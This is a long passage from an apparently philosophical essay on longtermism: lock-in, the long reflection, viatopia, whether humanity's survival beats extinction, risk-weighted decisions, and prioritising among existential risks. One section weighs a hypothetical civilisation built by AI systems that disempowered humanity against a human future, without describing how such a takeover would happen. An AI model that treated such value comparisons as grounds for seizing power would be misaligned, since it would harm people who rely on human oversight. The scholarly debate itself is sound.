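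Another test is whether rival moral views agree about what we would make permanent. A ban on creating lives at -100 would leave the vast mixed civilisation with 9.9 trillion beings at +10. That raises its total from 89 trillion to 99 trillion and its average from 8.9 to 10. Its value rises from -11 trillion to 0 with a critical level of 10, and from -10 trillion to 0 under the asymmetry. None of the population views we have applied to the ban opposes it. But these views disagree about whether the mixed civilisation is better than common-sense utopia, so a law that permanently settled how many beings there should be would fail this test.

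We should also ask whether people could still find and correct other mistakes. Rights to speak, vote and leave help people discover that their society is going wrong. In the same interview, MacAskill says he would rather lock in a way of deciding than a particular outcome, and compares this to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. The Constitution set procedures for elections and amendments, but it also protected a wrong from correction by barring any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves.

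Even a ban that passes all these tests has to specify whom it protects. A permanent law against torturing human beings might leave digital minds unprotected and make it harder to protect them later. It seems safer to set minimum protections that later generations can add to but not reduce.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. A permanent ban needs someone who can always enforce it, and that power could outlast the good intentions of those who hold it. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world in which terrorists can build weapons that might kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times because it is more authoritarian. Forming the government is the worse choice, because it keeps 95% of the value the future would have without the terrorists, compared with an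 expected 99% if no such government is formed.

The paper also suggests clauses that would make major international laws lapse unless people renewed them. Suppose such a clause gave people an 80% chance of later getting rid of the authoritarian controls without bringing back the danger. If we ignore the harm before then, the expected loss from forming the government would fall from 5% to 1%, and the two choices would be equally good. If the chance were above 80%, the world should form the government. But this assumes the government would let the clause take effect, and a government able to stop every terrorist could probably also stop a vote it didn't like.

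### The long reflection

If the people who decide later may be unwise or powerless, we could try to create conditions in which they are wise and able to act. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. A summary quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) attributes proposed lengths of "centuries (or more)" to Ord, tens of thousands of years to Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years to MacAskill.

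If the reference best would last a billion years, delaying it by 10,000 years would lose only 0.001% of its value, though that is as much wellbeing as a million years of common-sense utopia contains. On the total view, the delay is worth it if it raises the chance of reaching that future by 0.001 percentage points. People alive now would see the delay differently if it also held back cures for their diseases, and a person-affecting view would give that loss far more weight.

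What makes a long delay expensive is the risk of losing control during it. In the constitution example, even if later deciders are certain to use what they learn, waiting is worse than acting once the total chance of losing control exceeds about 36%. If the risk is the same every year, it has to stay below this level:

| Length of the reflection | Highest acceptable yearly risk of losing control |
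|---|---|
| 300 years | 1 in 660 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 years | 1 in 2.2 million |

Supporters can reply that the reflection begins only once humanity is safe. That makes the reflection more attractive but less useful, because by then we will have survived most foreseeable dangers without it. A civilisation that stays on one planet while it reflects also remains exposed to anything that could destroy that planet.

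Deciding in advance how long to deliberate also seems a mistake. We will probably learn more in the first century of careful thought than in the hundredth, while the risk may be just as high in both. We should continue only while what we expect to learn in the next century is worth the risk.

Hanson calls the proposal "a spectacularly bad idea". One danger is that stopping everyone from settling space for thousands of years would require an authority with power over everyone, and it might never give up that power. The reflection would then have caused the lock-in it was meant to postpone. A contributor to the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thinks Hanson's real disagreement is about values. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a future with very little of what people now value, and he doesn't seem to find it undesirable. That may explain why he sees little point in a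 long reflection, but people who want to protect present human values have just as much reason to fear the authority.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the separate objection that restrictions on physical progress could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. This is plausible if we learn about values partly by living in new ways, as Charlier's case suggests we sometimes must. A society that had debated for ten thousand years without trying anything might be very confident without being much wiser. The objection is weaker against a reflection that rules out only a few irreversible steps and leaves people free to experiment with everything else.

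### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a broader aim, which he calls viatopia. It is a temporary stage from which a society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, and people can aim for it without knowing what that future would be like. The long reflection is one possible version. He compares people planning the future to travellers lost in the wilderness, who should climb to higher ground even if they don't yet know where they are going.

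MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it, but past utopias often look appalling to later generations. Protopians, as he calls them, fix the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks this isn't enough if superintelligent AI brings many huge problems at once, because we would still need a way to decide which matter most. For example, we might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down so that we become better at making decisions first.

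His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. A society would want these whatever its goals, just as John Rawls thought any rational person would want health and freedom of thought. A viatopia should also keep a wide variety of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

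The list is sensible, but some of its items conflict. Institutions that are hard to overturn are themselves a partial lock-in, so somebody has to decide which ones deserve that protection. Keeping a wide variety of futures possible also keeps terrible ones possible. A viatopia should therefore close off some futures, and the tests for good lock-in can help us choose which. Several items would also help a dictator as much as anyone else, because abundance and advanced technology make a society more able to achieve whatever its rulers want.

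Competitive markets don't guarantee a good outcome, though one could argue that they are a viatopia we already have, because they don't require anyone to choose a destination. In economic theory, markets without failures reach a point where nobody can become better off unless someone else becomes worse off. A world with one blissful person and eight billion miserable ones can meet that condition. Whether the result is good depends largely on who owns what at the start, which the market doesn't determine.

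Charbel Raphael, commenting on the essay, doubts that viatopia is enough alone. He would combine it with a budget for solving the most pressing problems and local experiments in different ways of living. He expects the hard part to be creating the shared culture a viatopia needs, because shared values usually emerge from history rather than design. Still, he thinks the United Nations Charter shows that countries can agree on some things without becoming alike. Local experiments would also help people learn, since a failure in one city needn't commit anyone else.

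Because a viatopia is a stage on the way to another future, we have to judge it mainly by its prospects. Suppose we could either make common-sense utopia permanent or enter a viatopia that leads to the reference best with probability p and otherwise to extinction. By the gamble test, the viatopia is better if p is above common-sense utopia's score, which is 0.01 on the total view and about 0.51 if value has a ceiling and we count good and bad jointly. On the average view, common-sense utopia is as good as the reference best, so no value of p makes the viatopia better.

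A viatopia would be much easier to defend if it let people settle for common-sense utopia later. Even someone who holds the average view would then object only to the risk of losing control along the way. Someone who holds the total view would have to accept that the people in charge might settle for common-sense utopia.

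## A full case: is humanity's survival better than its extinction?

Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Pettigrew (2022) roughly estimates the losses in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*. If ten billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, people will live 10¹⁹ years in total. The smaller war eliminates fewer than 8,000 billion of those years, because the population recovers within a thousand years. The larger war eliminates nearly all of them, more than a million times as many.

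This argument assumes that the lost years would have been good ones. But humanity could survive in a permanent dictatorship, in common-sense utopia or in something much worse than either, so judging survival means judging a gamble. Suppose survival has a 50% chance of leading to common-sense utopia, a 40% chance of leading to the permanent dictatorship and a 10% chance of leading to the vast mixed civilisation. On the total view, its expected value in trillions a year is

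0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 89 ≈ 12.9

If suffering counts w times as heavily as happiness, this becomes 13.9 - w, so survival is better than an empty world as long as w is below about 13.9.

These probabilities leave out the extremes. One extreme is a long miserable future, the mirror image of the reference best, in which ten trillion beings live at -80. Even on the total view, a 2% chance of that future makes survival worse than nothing, and adding a 2% chance of the reference best makes survival good again. So we can't settle the question by working out humanity's most probable future.

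### Extinction may not leave an empty universe

So far we have compared survival with case 1, where humanity ends and nothing takes its place. In a real extinction, something might take humanity's place. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill considers what would happen if humans died out but most other mammals didn't. The Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and he thinks another species would more likely than not become intelligent enough to rebuild civilisation. If none did, or if all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

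If we take both figures as 50%, the chance that another civilisation replaces us is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives here rather than whether anyone does. If the replacement would be as good as our civilisation on average, preventing extinction is worth only a quarter of what it would be worth if no one would replace us. MacAskill also gives a 75% reduction as an example. A disaster that ended all life on Earth would be worse than one that killed only humans, because it would leave only aliens to replace us.

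More generally, let V be the expected value of the future if humanity survives, W the expected value of a replacement civilisation, and p the probability that there is one. Survival is better than extinction if

V > pW

Survival can be better than extinction even if humanity's future is bad. Suppose V is -10, W is -20 and p is 75%. Extinction then has an expected value of -15, which is worse than the -10 from survival. But if V is +10 and W is +20, extinction has an expected value of +15 and is better than survival, even though both civilisations are good.

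Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that a civilization that replaced humanity would probably be worse than we are by our own standards. Even after careful reflection, what we value may depend partly on human culture and on how human brains work, so our descendants are more likely to share it than aliens are. They think this should make pessimists much more inclined to prevent extinction. For optimists, it could make extinction look worse if they expect the replacement to be harmful, or less bad if they expect it to be just less good than humanity.

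The argument gives pessimists less reason to prefer humanity's survival than it seems to. With p at 75%, the replacement has to be more than a third worse than humanity before survival is better. The replacement would also start settling space much later than we would, when the expansion of the universe had put more galaxies permanently out of reach. Even a crueller species might therefore cause less suffering in total. We also know of only one technological civilisation, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that we can only guess whether others would be more compassionate.

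### What an AI takeover would put in our place

If AI systems disempowered or killed humanity, MacAskill points out, they would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. So although people often discuss AI takeover as a form of extinction, judging it requires comparing two civilisations. Knowing that a civilisation is better than an empty universe doesn't help with that comparison.

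MacAskill uses this point against people who think we can predictably affect the value of the far future only by ensuring that there is a civilisation in it. Many of them also want to prevent AI takeover, which requires judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason why we could make that judgement but not judge whether the world would go better under American or Chinese dominance. One could reply that all human futures are far more alike than any of them is like an AI-run future. MacAskill answers that human futures may still differ enormously in value, as common-sense utopia and the permanent dictatorship do.

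An AI civilisation might contain no feelings. If only wellbeing counts, it would then be worth the same as an empty universe, but it could also prevent anyone else from settling the space it occupied. Suppose, as before, that there is a 75% chance of a replacement as good as humanity. Ordinary extinction would then lose a quarter of V, while a takeover by unfeeling machines that kept everyone else out would lose all of it, making the takeover four times as bad for an optimist.

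Pessimists may prefer a future run by AI to one run by humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that nearly all moral views would prefer a future based on human values, because an AI with goals unrelated to ours might create many digital minds to do its work and not care how they felt. This conclusion seems too strong. An AI that doesn't care about other minds wouldn't aim to hurt them either, and humans might create far more beings who can suffer. On the asymmetry, unfeeling machines count as 0 and the vast mixed civilisation as -10 trillion. Which future is worse on such a view depends on whether the machines would feel anything and whether suffering would make them better at their jobs.

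### The case for a good future

Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume something close to the total view and concentrate on futures in which humanity settles space, because these contain nearly all the beings we should expect to exist. They first imagine today's world on a larger scale. Most people seem content with their lives. When researchers in the United States asked people how they felt at particular moments, average happiness was 65 out of 100. But for every human there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Most farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably bad, and most small wild animals die painfully after short lives.

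The total depends on how much small animals count. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the total is positive if an animal's weight is proportional to its number of neurons, and negative if the weight is proportional to the square root of that number. An insect with a millionth as many neurons as a human would count for a millionth as much under the first rule and a thousandth as much under the second. We don't know which rule is right, and other inputs to the model are also guesses, so changing them could reverse the result.

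Their main argument is about intentions. Future agents will probably have much more power to get what they want, so the value of the future depends on how their wishes compare with what we would want after careful reflection. Those wishes might match our reflective ones, concern different things, or be the exact opposite. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the first two are likely and the third isn't, because there are countless things to want and few are direct opposites of what we want. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips isn't opposed to happiness, just as we aren't opposed to paperclips. Some people are cruel, but most would prefer others to be happy if it required no sacrifice, and societies ban hurting people but not helping them.

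Agents with power can look after themselves, and they usually gain by cooperating. Powerless beings such as digital workers are a greater concern, and there may be far more of them. If nobody cares about these beings, how they feel will be a side effect of the work they do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think deliberate efforts to create happiness could outweigh such side effects because they would be much more efficient. Only about 20% of the energy a human body uses goes to the brain, only a fraction of that supports conscious experience, and even less supports our best moments. A mind designed to be happy could produce far more happiness with the same energy. A mind designed to suffer could likewise produce far more suffering, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect far fewer people to want to create one.

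For example, suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its resources on creating happy minds and 0.1% on creating tormented ones, and that each unit of resources spent on either produces 100 units of happiness or suffering. The other 98.9% of its resources produce half a unit of suffering each as a side effect. On average, one unit of resources then produces

1 - 0.1 - 0.49 ≈ 0.4

The total is positive even though 99% of the civilisation's resources go to activities that cause suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz can therefore think the future is good in expectation without thinking that most futures are good, as long as they think the good futures contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue.

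They add that humans might find and relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, which would give even someone who cares only about suffering a reason to want humanity to survive. But people who could reach suffering animals on other planets could also take animals to planets that have none, so we would have to know which they were more likely to do.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most views that judge the future by wellbeing, and negative expected value only on those that focus fairly strongly on suffering.

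### The case for a bad one

Nobody invented factory farming to hurt animals. Most people say they care about how farmed animals live, but meat consumption per person has been rising for more than fifty years. So a society of mostly well-meaning people can do enormous harm because the harm is convenient and the victims are powerless. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect factory farming to shrink or end as people care more about animals and substitutes become cheaper. That may be right, but the next group of victims could be harder to sympathise with. Digital minds, for example, might have no faces or voices, and their owners could copy them by the billion.

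Whether humanity stays on Earth matters because it could change our effect on wild animals. Humans have mostly reduced the number of wild animals by destroying their habitats, which counts in favour of survival if those animals' lives are bad on balance. Settling space could reverse this. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity fills a million planets with wildlife, or runs equally large simulations of it, the expected amount of wildlife is that of a thousand Earths. Removing every wild animal from Earth would offset only one of those. But people who spread animals through space would probably have the technology to improve the animals' lives, if they chose to use it.

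Good intentions may also not last. If different groups compete to settle space, those that expand most successfully will end up with most of it, whether or not they are kind. Paul Christiano replies that competition favours patience more than selfishness, since altruists who care about the distant future also have reason to gather resources and defend themselves. Carl Shulman adds that altruists would be at only a slight disadvantage against agents who care about nothing but expansion. Brian Tomasik is less hopeful, and observes that "human(e) values have only a mild degree of control in the present". Patient agents also need not be kind, since an immortal dictator who wants to rule for ever has as much reason to plan ahead as an altruist does.

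It may be easier to make a world bad than good. If value is a product of several factors, a good world needs all of them, while a world full of intense pain is terrible whatever else it has. Someone who thinks happiness is worth little without knowledge or freedom, but pain is always bad, should therefore expect many imperfect futures to be worse than nothing. Hedonists have less reason to expect this, because on their view simple happiness is good for the same reason that simple pain is bad.

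Evolution seems to have made pain stronger than pleasure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report several explanations from Shulman. Animals try to escape pain quickly, so it has to be intense to teach them anything in the short time it lasts. One serious injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating can do as much good. Boredom also limits how long we enjoy any one pleasure, because endless enjoyment would distract us from surviving. These explanations are a reason to worry about animals and digital copies of them. They don't apply to minds designed from scratch, so we can infer little from them about the average digital worker.

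An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far. In most s-risks people discuss, the suffering would be a side effect, like that of the unlucky 1% in the vast mixed civilisation. In others, it would be deliberate. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and that some might torture their enemies for entertainment. People might also create suffering to carry out a threat. Even an unlikely s-risk can determine whether the future is good or bad in expectation, as the example with a 2% chance of a long miserable future showed.

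### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of the questions here are factual, although we can't answer them now: how likely a replacement civilisation is, how future people will spend their resources, and whether digital workers will suffer. Others are moral: whether happiness can outweigh suffering, and whether it is good to add happy people to the world. How much an insect counts is both a factual and a moral question, because it depends on what the insect feels and how much those feelings matter compared with ours.

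A difference of either type can change the verdict on the civilisation that spends 1% of its resources on happy minds. With those facts fixed, its future is good if we count suffering less than about 1.7 times as heavily as happiness, and bad if we count it more heavily. It is clearly bad at any weight in MacAskill's suggested range of 4 to 10. If the civilisation spends 3% on happy minds instead, its future is good up to a weight of about 5, which is within MacAskill's range.

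Two people who disagree about whether survival is good should therefore compare both their forecasts and their moral weights. An optimist could accept a weight of 4 and expect a very generous civilisation, while a pessimist could accept equal weights and expect an indifferent one. Evidence about how people treat digital minds might bring these two closer to agreement. It would make no difference to someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture, unless it showed that there would be no torture.

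### Reasons that don't depend on future lives

Extinction could also be bad because it would harm people who are already alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that if everyone died now, there would be 7.6 billion premature deaths (the world population when the essay appeared). Most people would consider this a terrible harm even if they saw little or no value in creating happy lives. The essay concludes that even fairly small reductions in extinction risk could be very cost-effective on this basis.

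This reason applies only if extinction kills people. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and the last generation died of old age, nobody would die early. On the total view, the loss would still be almost as great as if a nuclear war killed everyone today, because nearly all the possible future lives would never exist in either case.

Samuel Scheffler's work suggests another reason to prefer survival, even to a peaceful extinction. Much of what people do now makes sense only if others come after them. Someone searching for a cure that may take a century to find would probably lose heart on learning that nobody would be alive to need it. The same goes for people who plant forests, preserve a language or pass on a religion. The end of humanity would damage these projects, and we can see why without adding up the wellbeing of future people.

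Reasons of this type depend on what kind of future we get. The contented subjects might have no interest in our languages or religions, and their rulers might forbid both, so someone who cares about handing on these traditions could find that future nearly as bad as extinction. These reasons also don't seem strong enough to justify a future full of torment. If we knew our descendants' lives would be unbearable, we could hardly insist on having descendants so that somebody would finish our work.

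### Choosing cautiously when the stakes are very large

Even if survival has a positive expected value, we might hesitate to accept the gamble. Pettigrew illustrates this with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same amount of extra pleasure from each new species she sees. She can visit one nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second visit has an expected value of 50 new species, but choosing the first seems quite rational.

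The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of choice that allows for this, called risk-weighted expected utility. For an option with only two possible outcomes, where P is the probability of the better one, its value is

[1 - R(P)] × worse outcome + R(P) × better outcome

The function R represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(P) = P, this is ordinary expected value. If R(P) = P², an even chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only 0.25, so Sheila values the second visit at 25 species and prefers the first. Suppose humanity's survival will lead either to the reference best or to its miserable mirror image. Someone who uses expected value prefers survival to an empty world if the good future is more than 50% likely. Someone with R(P) = P² prefers survival only if the good future is more than about 71% likely.

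Pettigrew applies the theory to a donor choosing between two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund works for a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation works for a painless end to humanity. He crucially assumes that trying to secure a long happy future also slightly raises the chance of a long miserable one, because the attempt may make the future long without making it happy. The changes in probability below are in units of one in ten billion, and value is in years of extremely happy human life.

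| Future | Value | Probability without a donation | Change from Happy Future Fund | Change from Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 | -2 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | About 99.9% | +2 | -2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | -6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | -10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 | -2 |

The Happy Future Fund has the highest expected value. It adds three units of probability to the best future and one to the worst, a net gain of about two billion years of extremely happy life. But Pettigrew shows that if R(P) = Pⁿ and n is above 1.5, the donor should prefer the Quiet End Foundation to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the Happy Future Fund. With n at 2, the one-in-a-million chance of the happy future gets a weight of one in a trillion, while the one-in-a-billion chance of the miserable future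 gets about two in a billion, 2,000 times as much.

The result also depends on what the Quiet End Foundation is assumed to achieve. Its two units are a fifth of the miserable future's probability, but only 0.02% of the happy future's. It is hard to see why hastening extinction would be a thousand times more effective at preventing one than the other. If the foundation reduced the probability of every future except extinction by the same proportion, a donor with n at 2 would do better to keep the money, because the loss from making the mediocre future less likely would be about a thousand times the gain from making the miserable one less likely. Pettigrew could restore his conclusion by assuming that the chance of the miserable future is above roughly one in a million. Many people would accept that assumption, so his argument still needs an answer.

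Pettigrew goes further and suggests that even people who like taking risks may have to choose cautiously here. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch below the summit. Five would go on and three would turn back. They agree about how good reaching the summit would be and how likely a fall is, and differ only in their attitudes to risk. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. He infers that when a choice could seriously harm other people, we should consider all their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. A choice about humanity's survival affects vast numbers of people, many of whom may be cautious.

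Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case differently. The leader may have a duty not to expose the others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor who doesn't know a patient's attitude to risk may still perform a risky operation that is beneficial in expectation, if the patient has agreed to it. Pettigrew's principle seems to rule the operation out because the patient might be cautious.

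They also doubt that we should defer to attitudes to risk that our own choice will create. Suppose you can have a child in your turbulent twenties, who will grow up to be cautious and is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or you can wait until your stable thirties and have a different child, who will grow up to love risk and is certain to have a satisfactory life. The cautious child's attitude implies that you should have waited, while the risk-loving child's attitude implies that you should have taken the gamble. Either choice is wrong according to the attitude of the child it produces, so a rule that defers to that attitude can't guide you. Decisions about extinction have the same problem, because they also determine who will live.

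These objections leave room for someone who is cautious on their own account, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that such caution can have strange results. Suppose every civilisation has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia worth +100 and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia worth -100, and all of them will turn out the same way. With R(P) = P², this gamble is worth -2, so a cautious person would prefer an empty planet. Now suppose a second planet will also develop a civilisation. If humanity waits before ending itself, there is an even chance that it will find a way to prevent the second civilisation from developing.

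For the cautious person, ending humanity at once is worth -2 and waiting is worth -15.5, even though waiting might stop a second unacceptable gamble. Waiting is worse because it adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this takes more weight away from the best outcome than from the worst. Someone who wanted to prevent suffering would have a reason to wait and help the other planet, but someone who only wanted to avoid risk would not.

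In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, a later version published in 2024, Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that the moral assumptions behind his argument must be wrong. He remains agnostic himself and doesn't treat the argument as proof that anyone should hasten extinction.

Even if extinction would be better than survival, it wouldn't follow that people should try to cause it, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue. Persuasion alone couldn't bring about extinction, because everyone would have to stop having children. Any realistic attempt would probably involve violence, and if it failed, it could leave the survivors in a poorer and more hostile world, making a long miserable future more likely. People who fear that future can instead work to prevent permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Shifting probability from a miserable future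 to a happy one is better than shifting the same probability to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk.

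## From verdicts to priorities among risks

A donor who knows which futures are good and which are bad still has to decide what to fund. The worst future may be so unlikely, or so hard to prevent, that the money does more good elsewhere. If an action makes one persistent state more likely and another less likely, its value is roughly

difference in value per year × years the difference lasts × change in probability

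On the total view, common-sense utopia is worth about 8 trillion a year more than the permanent dictatorship. Suppose an action shifts a one-in-a-million probability from the dictatorship to common-sense utopia, and the difference lasts a million years. The expected gain is about 8 trillion, as much as one extra year of common-sense utopia.

We also need to know how much of the difference is due to the action, because the same thing might have happened later anyway. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines the significance of a state of affairs as the average value it adds per unit of time, its persistence as how long it lasts, and its contingency as the share of that time for which the event that brought it about is responsible. Multiplying the three gives the value of the event.

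For example, suppose a campaign wins legal protection for digital minds in the vast mixed civilisation, and this raises the hundred billion sufferers from -100 to +10. The significance is 11 trillion a year. If the protection lasts 10,000 years, but people would have introduced it 2,000 years later without the campaign, the contingency is 20%. The campaign is then worth

11 trillion × 10,000 × 0.2 = 2.2 × 10¹⁶

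Someone who forgot about contingency would overestimate its value fivefold.

### Three actions, three rankings

Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 20% chance of the permanent dictatorship, a 50% chance of common-sense utopia and a 30% chance of the vast mixed civilisation. A donor can pay for one of three actions:

- **Action A** cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.
- **Action B** moves 0.1 percentage points of probability from the dictatorship to common-sense utopia.
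- **Action C** raises the unlucky 1% to +10 in 0.1 percentage points' worth of futures with the mixed civilisation.

We assume for now that all the states last equally long, so we can compare the actions by their expected gain per year. On the total view, survival is worth 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 89 ≈ 30.7 trillion a year, and action A gains a thousandth of that. Action B gains a thousandth of the 7.98 trillion difference between the dictatorship and common-sense utopia, and action C gains a thousandth of 11 trillion.

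| View | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 0.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Suffering counts 20 times | -2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.8 × 10¹⁰ | 20 × 10¹⁰ |
| Average, with an empty future at 0 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The best action differs between the views. On the total view, it is preventing extinction, because survival may lead to the mixed civilisation, which accounts for 26.7 of the 30.7 trillion. If suffering counts 20 times as heavily as happiness, the mixed civilisation is worth -101 trillion, so preventing extinction does harm and relieving the sufferers is by far the best action. On the average view, the mixed civilisation's size doesn't add to its value. Action B ranks first because it replaces lives at +2 with lives at +80, while action C raises the average only from 8.9 to 10.

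The order of the actions changes at suffering weights below 20. Action C overtakes action A at a weight of about 2.5, and action B does so at about 8.6. Above about 11.2, preventing extinction is harmful. Actions B and C are improvements under all three views in the table, which matters to a donor who is unsure which view is right and wants to avoid doing harm.

The ranking can also change with the facts. If there is a 75% chance that an equally good civilisation would eventually replace us, the value of action A on the total view falls by about three quarters, to 0.77 × 10¹⁰, and A drops from first place to last, just behind action B. The ranking also depends on how much the donor's money can achieve. If moving 0.4 points from dictatorship to utopia cost the same as cutting extinction risk by 0.1 points, action B would be slightly better than action A on the total view.

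### How long the difference lasts

We have assumed so far that the three differences last equally long, which is unlikely. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* lists four things that determine the value of trying to make a lasting difference: how much better the target state is than its alternative, how much people can raise its probability, how long it lasts, and how long the alternative would have lasted. The last is easy to overlook, but if a dictatorship would have fallen within ten years anyway, preventing it gains only ten years of freedom.

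He models this with events that cancel an action's effect, which he calls exogenous nullifying events. If someone prevents human extinction, for example, a later war that kills everyone would cancel the effect, since humanity would be gone either way. The effect would also end at the point when another civilisation would have arisen in our place, because from then on there would have been a civilisation in either case.

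Let r be the expected number of such events per year. The probability that none has happened by time t is e^(-rt). If p is the change in probability that the action makes, v is the difference in value per year, and humanity never leaves the solar system, the action is worth

EV = p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(-rt) dt ≈ pv/r

T is the time when the solar system becomes uninhabitable, and the approximation holds if r is not too small. In effect, r is a discount rate, and the difference lasts 1/r years on average. If r is 1 in 10,000, that is 10,000 years.

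In Tarsney's other model, humanity settles space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars it reaches, n(t), then grows roughly with the cube of time. If v_E is the yearly value on Earth and v_S the yearly value around each star, the action is worth

EV = p × ∫₀ᵀ [v_E + v_S × n(t)] e^(-rt) dt

T is now the time when the last stars burn out. Because later years are worth much more than earlier ones, r matters far more than it does on Earth. Over some ranges, dividing r by ten multiplies the action's value by ten thousand.

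Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries with spending it on reducing existential risk. The public health programmes would buy an estimated 10,000 years of healthy life. For existential risk, he makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that long by only one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The table shows the value of reducing the risk, with the value of the public health programmes set at 1.

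| Nullifying events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If humanity settles space, reducing the risk is the better use of the money as long as r is below about 1 in 7,400. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below about 1 in 80 million. Tarsney finds this very demanding, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves may be higher. The limit is this low largely because his other estimates are pessimistic. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and the solar system came to hold 100 times as much value as Earth does today, even an r of 1 in 200 would be low enough.

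Nobody knows what r is, and this uncertainty favours the long-term action. Suppose we think there is only one chance in a thousand that humanity settles space, and if it does, one chance in a thousand that r is a millionth or less. Reducing the risk is still worth at least 47 times as much as the public health programmes. But nearly all of that value comes from a scenario to which we give one chance in a million, and even in that scenario our $1 million is very unlikely to make the difference. Tarsney thinks the case for the long term could rest on combined probabilities of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, which raises the charge of fanaticism again. Someone who thinks settlement is likely and r is probably small has much less reason to worry about this.

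Tarsney's model also affects how we rank long-term actions. He suspects that r is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or make it themselves if we don't. On the total view, action B's effect has to last almost four times as long as action A's to be worth as much. If reforms are easier to undo than extinction, B's effect will probably not last as long as A's.

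A state can also last without staying better than its alternative. Tarsney suggests that a civilisation might survive for a very long time while its institutions and morals drift between good and bad. Suppose ten trillion beings spend half their history at +80 and the other half at -80. On the total view, their survival is worth nothing, however long it lasts. Tarsney doubts that the good and bad periods would cancel out exactly, because that would be a strange coincidence. This is a fair defence of action A, but it doesn't help action B. If societies drift, one that starts as a common-sense utopia and one that starts as a dictatorship may have the same prospects after a few centuries, even if those prospects are good on average.

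### Maxipok

Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that avoids most of these calculations. Under this rule, people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's definition counts the permanent dictatorship as such a catastrophe. Action B raises the probability of an OK outcome by 0.1 points. Action A raises it by only 0.08 points, because a fifth of the futures it rescues are dictatorships. Action C doesn't raise it at all, since the mixed civilisation already counts as OK on the total view. Maxipok ranks B first, A second and C last. The average view gives the same order, but on the total view action A is nearly four times as good as action B.

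*Beyond Existential Risk* has a formula that shows where the rule goes wrong. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with catastrophes counted as 0. The subscript x stands for taking an action, and b for wasting the time or money instead. The gain from the action is

(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)

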